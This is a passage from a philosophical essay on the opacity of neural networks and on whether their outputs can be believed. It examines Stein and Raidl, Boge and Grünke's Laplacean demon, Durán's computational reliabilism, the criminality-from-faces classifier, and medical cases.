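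Beisbart also distinguishes three levels of explanation for an outcome: the hardware, the computations and the model they carry out. People can explain a climate simulation's outcome at the level of the model because scientists wrote its equations about air and oceans. A trained network comes with no such equations. I think this weakens Søgaard's comparison with mass. We can easily combine volume and density because we already have the concept of mass and know what it is good for, whereas a hidden unit may combine 64 pixels into a quantity for which nobody has a concept. Unfamiliar variables may not be enough to make a network opaque, but they probably make it harder to understand than its size alone would suggest.

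### Is some opacity independent of the reader?

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that accounts derived from Humphreys rely too heavily on what agents lack, such as technical skill, to explain opacity. In his view, some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from anyone's limits, doesn't change when those limits do, and therefore can't be explained by them. The second condition suggests a test. If a more capable reader would find the process less opaque, the opacity depends at least partly on the reader.

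In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) make a similar claim about training. They ask why the weights change as they do, for example why one network settles on good weights quickly while another never does. They conclude that the opacity of this process comes from the structure of learning, not from "lack of access or cognitive limitation", and they identify three features of training that contribute to it.

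The first is sensitivity to how the weights start. Two sets of random starting weights may come from distributions that differ only in their spread, yet one network learns its task and the other fails to. The second is feedback. At each step, training changes a weight $w_i$ according to

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}\big(w^{(n)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the cost described earlier) and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The slope depends on all the current weights, so every weight influences how the others change, and they influence it in return. The third is sensitivity to the training data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a change to one training image, too small for a person to see, reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

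These features certainly make training difficult to predict. But they can occur in systems that people understand well. Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity with a formula from population biology, $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$. If $x$ starts at 0.51, it is about 0.530 after ten steps, but if it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996. This looks mysterious until one writes $x_n$ as $\sin^2\theta_n$. Since $4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2 2\theta$, each step simply doubles the angle:

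$$x_n = \sin^2\!\big(2^n \theta_0\big)$$

After ten steps, the formula has multiplied any difference between two starting angles by 1,024. The system is as sensitive as before, but someone who knows about the angle can explain the sensitivity in one sentence. They can also calculate the tenth value without calculating the first nine.

Feedback and sensitivity to order can be just as transparent. In the earlier example of a single parameter that moves halfway towards each target, the size of each step depends on where the previous steps left the parameter, and the order of the examples affects the result, yet anyone can follow the process. So if we apply Søgaard's test, none of these three features is enough to make a small system opaque. They become a serious obstacle when millions of weights interact over thousands of steps and nobody has found a simpler description.

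Stein and Raidl's definition of understanding also brings in human limits. They say that researchers lack pragmatic understanding of the starting weights and the training data. Pragmatic understanding means recognising the characteristic consequences of a choice without exact calculation and being able to control the result. Their evidence is that experts can't anticipate what a choice will do. That depends on the experts as well as the network, because someone who could work through the whole training process in a second would know what each choice led to before making it.

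Stein and Raidl are right that access doesn't remove the opacity, since the researchers in their examples have the code, the data and every weight. They may also be right that some of the opacity can't be removed without changing how networks learn. But this doesn't show that human limits don't contribute to it. There may be no way to answer many questions about a network without doing the full calculation, and people need a shortcut only because they can't do that calculation themselves.

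### A reader without limits

We can test these claims further by imagining a reader with perfect memory and unlimited speed. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, use such a reader to separate two kinds of opacity. Their demon comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence so vast that both past and future would be present to it. Opacity is *contingent* if it depends on what a particular reader can do, and *fundamental* if it would affect any reader. Leaving out a term for the reader's nature, they define a process as fundamentally opaque when

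$$\forall X\;\forall t\;\exists i\;\big(R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)\big)$$

At every time, every reader lacks some information about the process that is relevant to that reader. Humphreys's essential opacity is similar, except that it concerns one reader rather than all of them.

Boge and Grünke find it hard to give an undisputed example of fundamental opacity. Their candidate comes from a version of quantum theory in which every particle has an exact velocity but no experiment could ever reveal it. Software is different because its rules are written down. One simulation of particle collisions at CERN may involve about a million lines of code, which a computer translates into perhaps 100 million instructions. The demon could read all of them, though no person ever will, and it could likewise follow every step of a network's forward pass.

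The demon would also have no trouble with the NP-hard searches described earlier, because each has a finite number of cases and the demon's speed is unlimited. If a computer searches through all the subsets of a network's inputs, making it a billion times faster lets it handle only about 30 more inputs in the same time. The difficulty would therefore remain for any reader with a fixed speed and a deadline, even one vastly faster than a human, so human slowness can't be the only cause. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) includes such a deadline when it defines opacity as the inability to survey the steps in time for the person who has to decide.

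The demon might calculate the network's outputs without understanding the network, since, as Boge and Grünke point out, carrying out an algorithm need not immediately bring insight. They refer to the physicist Richard Feynman's view that someone understands an equation if they can tell what its solutions are like without solving it. But the demon could run the network on every possible image, after every possible change to its weights, and so answer all of Beisbart's questions about what would have happened. It could also search through all descriptions of the network and find the shortest accurate one. It is hard to see what else it would need to know about how the network turns inputs into outputs.

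Some questions would still have no single answer. The demon would know everything about the program "$a$ or $b$" but have three different scores for how much $a$ contributed. It would also find several circuits that reproduce the behaviour of some small networks. The person asking would have to say which score they wanted, or which behaviour the circuit had to match, because the demon would already know everything about the program and the networks.

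Boge and Grünke observe that nobody can work out from a finished network which training steps led to it. They call this opacity induced by the method, because the software adjusts the weights without anyone guiding the individual steps. They still classify it as contingent, since the demon could repeat the training run if it knew the data and the starting weights.

If those records are gone, even unlimited intelligence may not be enough. Suppose the parameter that moves halfway towards each target ends at 0.25, after seeing example A (target 1) and example B (target 0) once each. It may have started at 0 and seen A first, moving to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Or it may have started at −1 and seen B first, moving to −0.5 and then to 0.25. Without A it would have ended at 0 in the first case and at −0.5 in the second, so A's influence is either 0.25 or 0.75. No analysis of the final value alone can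 determine which.

This fits Alvarado's three conditions well. The gap in knowledge comes from missing information, which belongs to neither of Durán's two sources. A better memory or faster thinking would not close the gap, and the network's complexity does not cause it, because this network has one parameter and two training examples.

### Shrinking the network

The opposite experiment keeps the reader the same and shrinks the network. If Søgaard's hypothesis is right, every network should become readable once it is small enough. Burrell's digit network looks like a counterexample, because its hidden units don't match any recognisable strokes. Retraining it from different random weights would also very probably produce different units.

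The differences between two trained networks are weaker evidence of opacity than they seem, because some are superficial. If we reorder the 25 hidden units and move their connections with them, the network computes the same function. We can also reverse the sign of a unit's incoming weights and bias, which changes its value from $h$ to $1 - h$, and then adjust the next layer's weights and biases to compensate. Together, these operations give $25! \times 2^{25}$, or about $5 \times 10^{32}$, networks that look different but give the same output for every image.

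Even real differences between the hidden units don't have to make a network opaque. Boge and Grünke introduce neural networks with one that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This is the same logic as Søgaard's rule about cylinders and boxes. A network with two hidden rectifiers and nine parameters can do it in at least two ways:

$$y = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0,\,x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

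$$y = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\,x_2 - x_1)$$

In the first network, one hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, and the other turns on only when both inputs are on, which cancels the count. In the second, each hidden unit responds when its own input is on and the other is off. The two networks use different hidden units, but a reader can understand either one in a minute. If retraining replaced one with the other, the reader would have to start again, but neither network would be opaque.

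The better evidence against Søgaard is that people can't say what the digit network's hidden units do together. Whether this refutes his hypothesis depends on what "small" means. With 1,885 parameters, the network is small for a computer but far too large for a person to hold in working memory. Since Søgaard's argument about size relies on short-term memory, he could reasonably reply that the network isn't small in the relevant sense.

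But this reply makes the hypothesis untestable, because if a model counts as small only when a person can hold its workings in mind, no small model can be opaque. Testing the hypothesis would require a measure of size that doesn't depend on whether people understand the model. The number of parameters is an obvious choice, but a poor one. A linear model with a million equal weights may only check whether at least half of its inputs are on, which anyone can understand. A network with 34 parameters or fewer was too difficult for most people in the experiment by Slack and colleagues. That result doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because Søgaard's definition concerns experts and the participants had no special training.

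The digit network counts against a simple version of the memory explanation, because memorising every weight would not help anyone explain an output. The reader lacks a shorter account of how the hidden units work together. Nobody has proved that no such account exists. The weights of the networks that do clock arithmetic would also have looked meaningless to someone who had not thought of using a Fourier transform. So the digit network is opaque on inspection, as Søgaard's definition requires, but further research might make it less so.

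### Can we measure the two sources separately?

For the question of how a network turns an input into an output, Burrell's idea of a mismatch fits these cases better than two separate sources do. Let $L$ be the length of the shortest description that answers a reader's question accurately enough, and let $C$ be the longest description the reader can take in. The network is opaque to that reader if

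$$L > C$$

or if nobody can find the short description in time. Making the network simpler may lower $L$, and giving the reader more time or a notebook may raise $C$. Asking how much of the opacity is due to each is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. If a description of 1,000 items is too long for someone who can take in 100, we could equally say that the network is ten times too complicated or that the person's capacity is ten times too small.

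Even if opacity is a single mismatch between a network and its reader, Durán's distinction still helps explain why two cases differ. If the same person understands one network but not another, the explanation must lie in the networks, and if only one of two people understands the same network, it must lie in the people. The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy, because pruning a network and training its readers are different ways to reduce the mismatch.

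However, training the readers can change $L$ as well as $C$, because the length of a description depends on which concepts the reader already has. "It adds angles, at five speeds" is a short description only for someone who knows how to add angles on a circle. A reader who has never studied trigonometry would need several more pages of explanation for the same 227,000 parameters.

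## Can an output be believed when nobody knows what drove it?

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network must decide whether to believe it, even when nobody can give her a short enough account of how the network reached it. Durán treats the algorithm's complexity and the doctor's limits as the same problem, because either one leaves her belief without justification. He compares two views of what would justify it.

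On the first view, transparency, a person has to know how the algorithm arrived at its output. She is justified in believing the output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path that led to it, and she has reasons to think the algorithm really took this path. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that combined biomedical papers with drug data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Its diagram of relations between drugs, genes and diseases showed baricitinib blocking a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells. For a defender of transparency, access to this diagram justifies believing the suggestion.

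The second view is Durán's own, computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. A person can therefore be justified in believing an output even when nobody knows what drove it.

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) sets out an earlier version of this view for computer simulations, adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge. Goldman compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too, whereas an unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck. Similarly, a true output from a reliable system is not just a lucky guess.

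Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek indirectly require someone to show that the process is reliable. A researcher can believe a simulation's result without going through its steps, but if she relies on a test to show that the simulation is reliable, she needs reasons to trust the test. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. So reliabilism faces the same regress that Durán and Jongsma raise against explanation tools.

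### Three types of reliability indicator

People can't observe reliability directly, so Durán lists indicators of it, which he sorts into three types:

- Technical performance covers how people collect the data, choose the architecture, measure errors and compare outputs with known cases. It also includes the record of methods that worked or failed before. One notorious failure was the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
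- Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the system makes use of accepted concepts and theories, and whether people who know the subject helped to build it.
- The social construction of reliability covers what happens when other researchers debate the outputs, try to replicate them and compare them with what they already know. After BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, for example, critics warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on when to rely on the suggestion.

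None of these indicators is decisive, and how much each one counts depends on the context. Durán admits he has no complete answer for what to do when indicators conflict, as they do in his main example.

### A network that sorted faces

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four programs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used photographs of 1,856 people and claimed to have controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression. Biometric Update's *Shanghai researchers create AI system detecting criminals from face features* reports that police provided the 730 photographs of criminals. The best of the four was a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier.

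This network classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly, according to a passage from the original paper quoted in *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020). Someone who always answered "non-criminal" would have been right about 61% of the time. Durán gives the accuracy as about 95%, but this figure comes from a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.954. The AUC is the chance that the network scores a random photo of a criminal higher than a random photo of a non-criminal.

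Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the two sets of photographs differed in some way the network could detect, but it does not show that the difference had anything to do with crime.

Durán accepts that the network did well on many technical indicators but still considers it unreliable. Its two categories have no connection with criminal psychology, social research on crime or the laws that determine who counts as a criminal. Some of the men labelled "criminal" were only wanted by the police. He thinks psychologists and legal experts should have been involved, but they were not. He calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis". He also points out that a wrong theory can predict well, as Ptolemy's model of the planets did, and that researchers can raise a network's accuracy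 through their choice of data and settings.

These are good reasons to reject the network, but the example is less successful as an argument against transparency. Durán says that Wu and Zhang reasoned in a circle by looking at the network's internal functions to justify its outputs. But they relied on measured accuracy, which is one of his own technical indicators of reliability. Nobody had shown what drove the outputs, so the case shows the danger of relying on one indicator more than the danger of relying on transparency.

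The case also raises a problem for defining reliability as being right most of the time. Suppose the network had an error rate of 10.5% for criminals and non-criminals alike, and a city used it on 10,000 men, of whom 100 were criminals. It would correctly flag about 90 of the criminals but also about 1,040 of the other men. Nearly 90% of its outputs would be true, yet only about 8% of the men it called criminals would be criminals. To decide whether to believe a particular output, a person needs to know how reliable the system is for outputs of that kind. Durán discusses Humphreys's related worry that rare errors can be serious enough to make a system unreliable.

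### Could anyone have found the flaw from outside?

Critics found a serious flaw without analysing the network. *Case Study*, from Calling Bullshit, a website about reasoning with data, argues that the key is to look at the training photographs. Bowyer and colleagues likewise attribute the high accuracy to differences between the two sets of photographs that had nothing to do with criminality. The police supplied the photos of criminals, while the others came from the web. If men looked slightly more cheerful in the web photos, for example, a network could separate the two sets by the curve of the mouth.

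In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang complained that some critics had misrepresented their work. According to Durán, they also changed the network's architecture, retrained it and got the same accuracy. This result does not answer the objection, because a different network trained on the same photographs could pick up the same irrelevant difference. A better test would be to photograph everyone with the same camera under the same conditions and see whether the accuracy stayed the same. This test would not require knowing how the network works.

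However, the critics already doubted that faces reveal criminality, so they had a reason to examine the photographs. A network that reads X-rays would be harder to suspect, because X-rays do show disease. If most of the sick patients in its training data came from one hospital, the network might have learned to recognise that hospital's scanner. Someone could discover this by testing the network on patients from other hospitals, but only if they thought to do so or happened to have the right data. An attribution that highlighted the edge of the image instead of the lungs might lead them to run that test. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanation tools could argue that these tools would also have exposed the problem with the face classifier.

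### Evidence that links the model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists can use an opaque network to understand something in the world, such as a disease. She argues that the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

She compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so the network's classifications can help them understand why they should treat some moles and not others. The second, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record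 of the test is weak evidence that a patient has it. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the diseases themselves.

The third network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given pictures of one gay man and one straight man, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for a dating profile. The three networks are equally opaque, but people can learn more from some than from others, so Sullivan concludes that opacity does not explain the difference.

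The comparison shows that opacity is not the only obstacle, but Sullivan's argument still requires some knowledge of how a network works. She says that people who knew only the inputs and outputs would have very limited understanding, and she relies on saliency maps to check whether a network uses an irrelevant clue, such as snow in the background of wolf photographs. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps hardly change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Opacity can therefore add to link uncertainty, because researchers who can't trust the map will be less sure what the network responds to and will have weaker evidence for the link.

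### Using a readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. A simple explanation that matched a network on every input would make the network unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs, and a judge or doctor may not know which. Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences, a few simple rules can do about as well as a complicated model.

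A medical case that Durán discusses supports her. Pneumonia patients with asthma had a low predicted risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had given these patients more intensive care, so fewer of them died. The prediction was accurate for the patients in the data, but a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would put them in danger. Researchers noticed the pattern because they had also trained a set of readable rules on the same data, and one rule linked asthma to lower risk. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same extra care.

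Readable models do not solve every problem. One of Wu and Zhang's four programs was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, and they reported that it also performed well. A simpler model trained on misleading photographs is still misleading, though its weights may make the mistake easier to notice. People may also miss errors in a model they can read. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, those who saw the apartment formula were worse at correcting its obvious error. Rudin's claim about accuracy is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, and nobody has a short list of rules that can write a translation or a computer program as well as a large language model.

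### Checking the output instead of the network

People can ignore how a network reached its output when they have another way to check it. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity is mainly a problem when scientists treat an output as a finding. It does little harm when the output only suggests what to investigate, because any finding then rests on other evidence.

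One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Attribution scores showed that three of the geometric quantities mattered most. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples, corrected the guess and proved that for every knot $K$ of a certain large class,

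$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, $c$ is a constant, vol measures the size of the space around the knot, and inj measures its narrowness. The proof would be just as good if the network had been wrong about many knots, or right for a bad reason. The attribution scores saved time, but the mathematicians could have found the important quantities without them by trying different combinations of inputs.

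In Duede's other example, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists then found that three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in its forecasts. They could use these quantities to improve the theory and then test it in the usual way.

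The earthquake network, like the face classifier, was accurate but had no accepted theory built into it. Anyone who required such a theory from the start would have dismissed a useful discovery. Durán allows for this because he thinks mere data analysis can be valuable if scientists later assess its outputs against what they know. But then much of the justification comes from the later assessment, not from the network's reliability. Duede goes further, writing that nobody has yet established a way to justify outputs as findings without appealing to either the network's logic or its past accuracy, although computational reliabilism is meant to provide one.

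A network can also write a mathematical proof, for example in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. If the checker accepts the proof, mathematicians have very good reason to believe the theorem, even if they know nothing about how the network found the proof. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. If the network writes the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves.

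When a network produces both machine-checked and unchecked proofs, the checked ones are not direct evidence that the others are correct. If people find simpler results easier to formalise, or leave out a formal proof because the attempt revealed a gap, the unchecked proofs will contain more errors than the checked ones. A Lean proof may also be too long for anyone to read, and belief in the theorem then depends on the checker's reliability. Reliabilism suits this case well, since the checker does one precisely defined task and experts can examine its program.

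A diagnosis usually can't be checked in this way, because the output "malignant" doesn't come with the steps that support it, as a proof does. A doctor may be able to test the output independently by ordering a biopsy. If the biopsy is dangerous or the patient needs treatment at once, the doctor has to decide whether to rely on the network without that test.

### From believing to acting

Even a justified belief may not be enough to justify acting on it. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clinician who has good reason to believe an algorithm's diagnosis of cancer. Whether she should give the patient chemotherapy also depends on moral considerations. Durán and Jongsma agree that their own argument concerns only belief.

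But Véliz and colleagues argue that medical algorithms often mix the two. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If neither the doctor nor the patient can find out these assumptions, they can't discuss whether the patient shares them, which undermines informed consent. Evidence of reliability does not help, because the algorithm may reliably recommend what somebody else would want. To avoid this, a hospital could use the algorithm only to predict the results of each treatment and let the patient choose between them, though even a diagnosis can depend on judgements about what counts as healthy.

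An algorithm's reliability can also decline over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may keep treating the postcode as a danger sign and overestimate how serious residents' cancers are. Durán accepts that reliability can depend on time and place, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often failed to match those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. People would normally notice a decline as errors accumulate, but in the factory example they might not, because a patient who has an unnecessary operation and recovers looks like a success.

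Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised controlled trials, not Durán's indicators, can reveal such overtreatment. A trial would do so by comparing similar patients who did and did not follow the algorithm's advice. Durán could reply that his indicators allow for trials, since he mentions clinical trials as a way to assess a drug that an algorithm proposes. But trials take years, and somebody first has to suspect that one is needed. A doctor who could see that the postcode had raised the patient's risk score might remember that the factory had closed. Knowing what drove an output therefore has a practical advantage, even for someone who accepts reliabilism.

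### Doctors are opaque too

Doctors also prescribe treatments whose workings they don't understand. Véliz and colleagues point out that people took aspirin for many years before anyone knew how it worked, though its mechanism stays the same while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Patients also rely on doctors without knowing what goes on in the doctors' brains.

Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in Eric, who has trouble breathing at night, he suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Asking Mary may not settle the question, because psychologists have found that people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable, so she could sincerely deny a bias that she has. Brain scans can't recover the exact computation behind her diagnosis, and nobody has a record of everything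 that shaped her judgement. By contrast, anyone with access to a network can print every step of its computation, and its developers can keep a record of its training. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, although there may be other reasons to prefer a human doctor.

He is right that a network is easier to inspect, but patients usually trust Mary because she passed examinations, holds a licence and works with colleagues who may notice her mistakes, not because they can follow her reasoning. These are much like Durán's indicators, so the comparison supports reliabilism about both doctors and networks. It also shows how much the indicators depend on experience. Medical schools have had a long time to learn which examinations identify good doctors, while a network can pass a test by using something its examiners would never think of, such as the source of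 a photograph. One network may also make the same mistake in thousands of hospitals, whereas Mary's colleagues probably don't share her experience with eyebrows.

A hospital could test a network for Mary's bias by showing it thousands of patients' records and photographs twice, changing only the eyebrows the second time, and comparing the diagnoses. It could not test Mary this way, because she would soon notice that she was seeing the same patients again.
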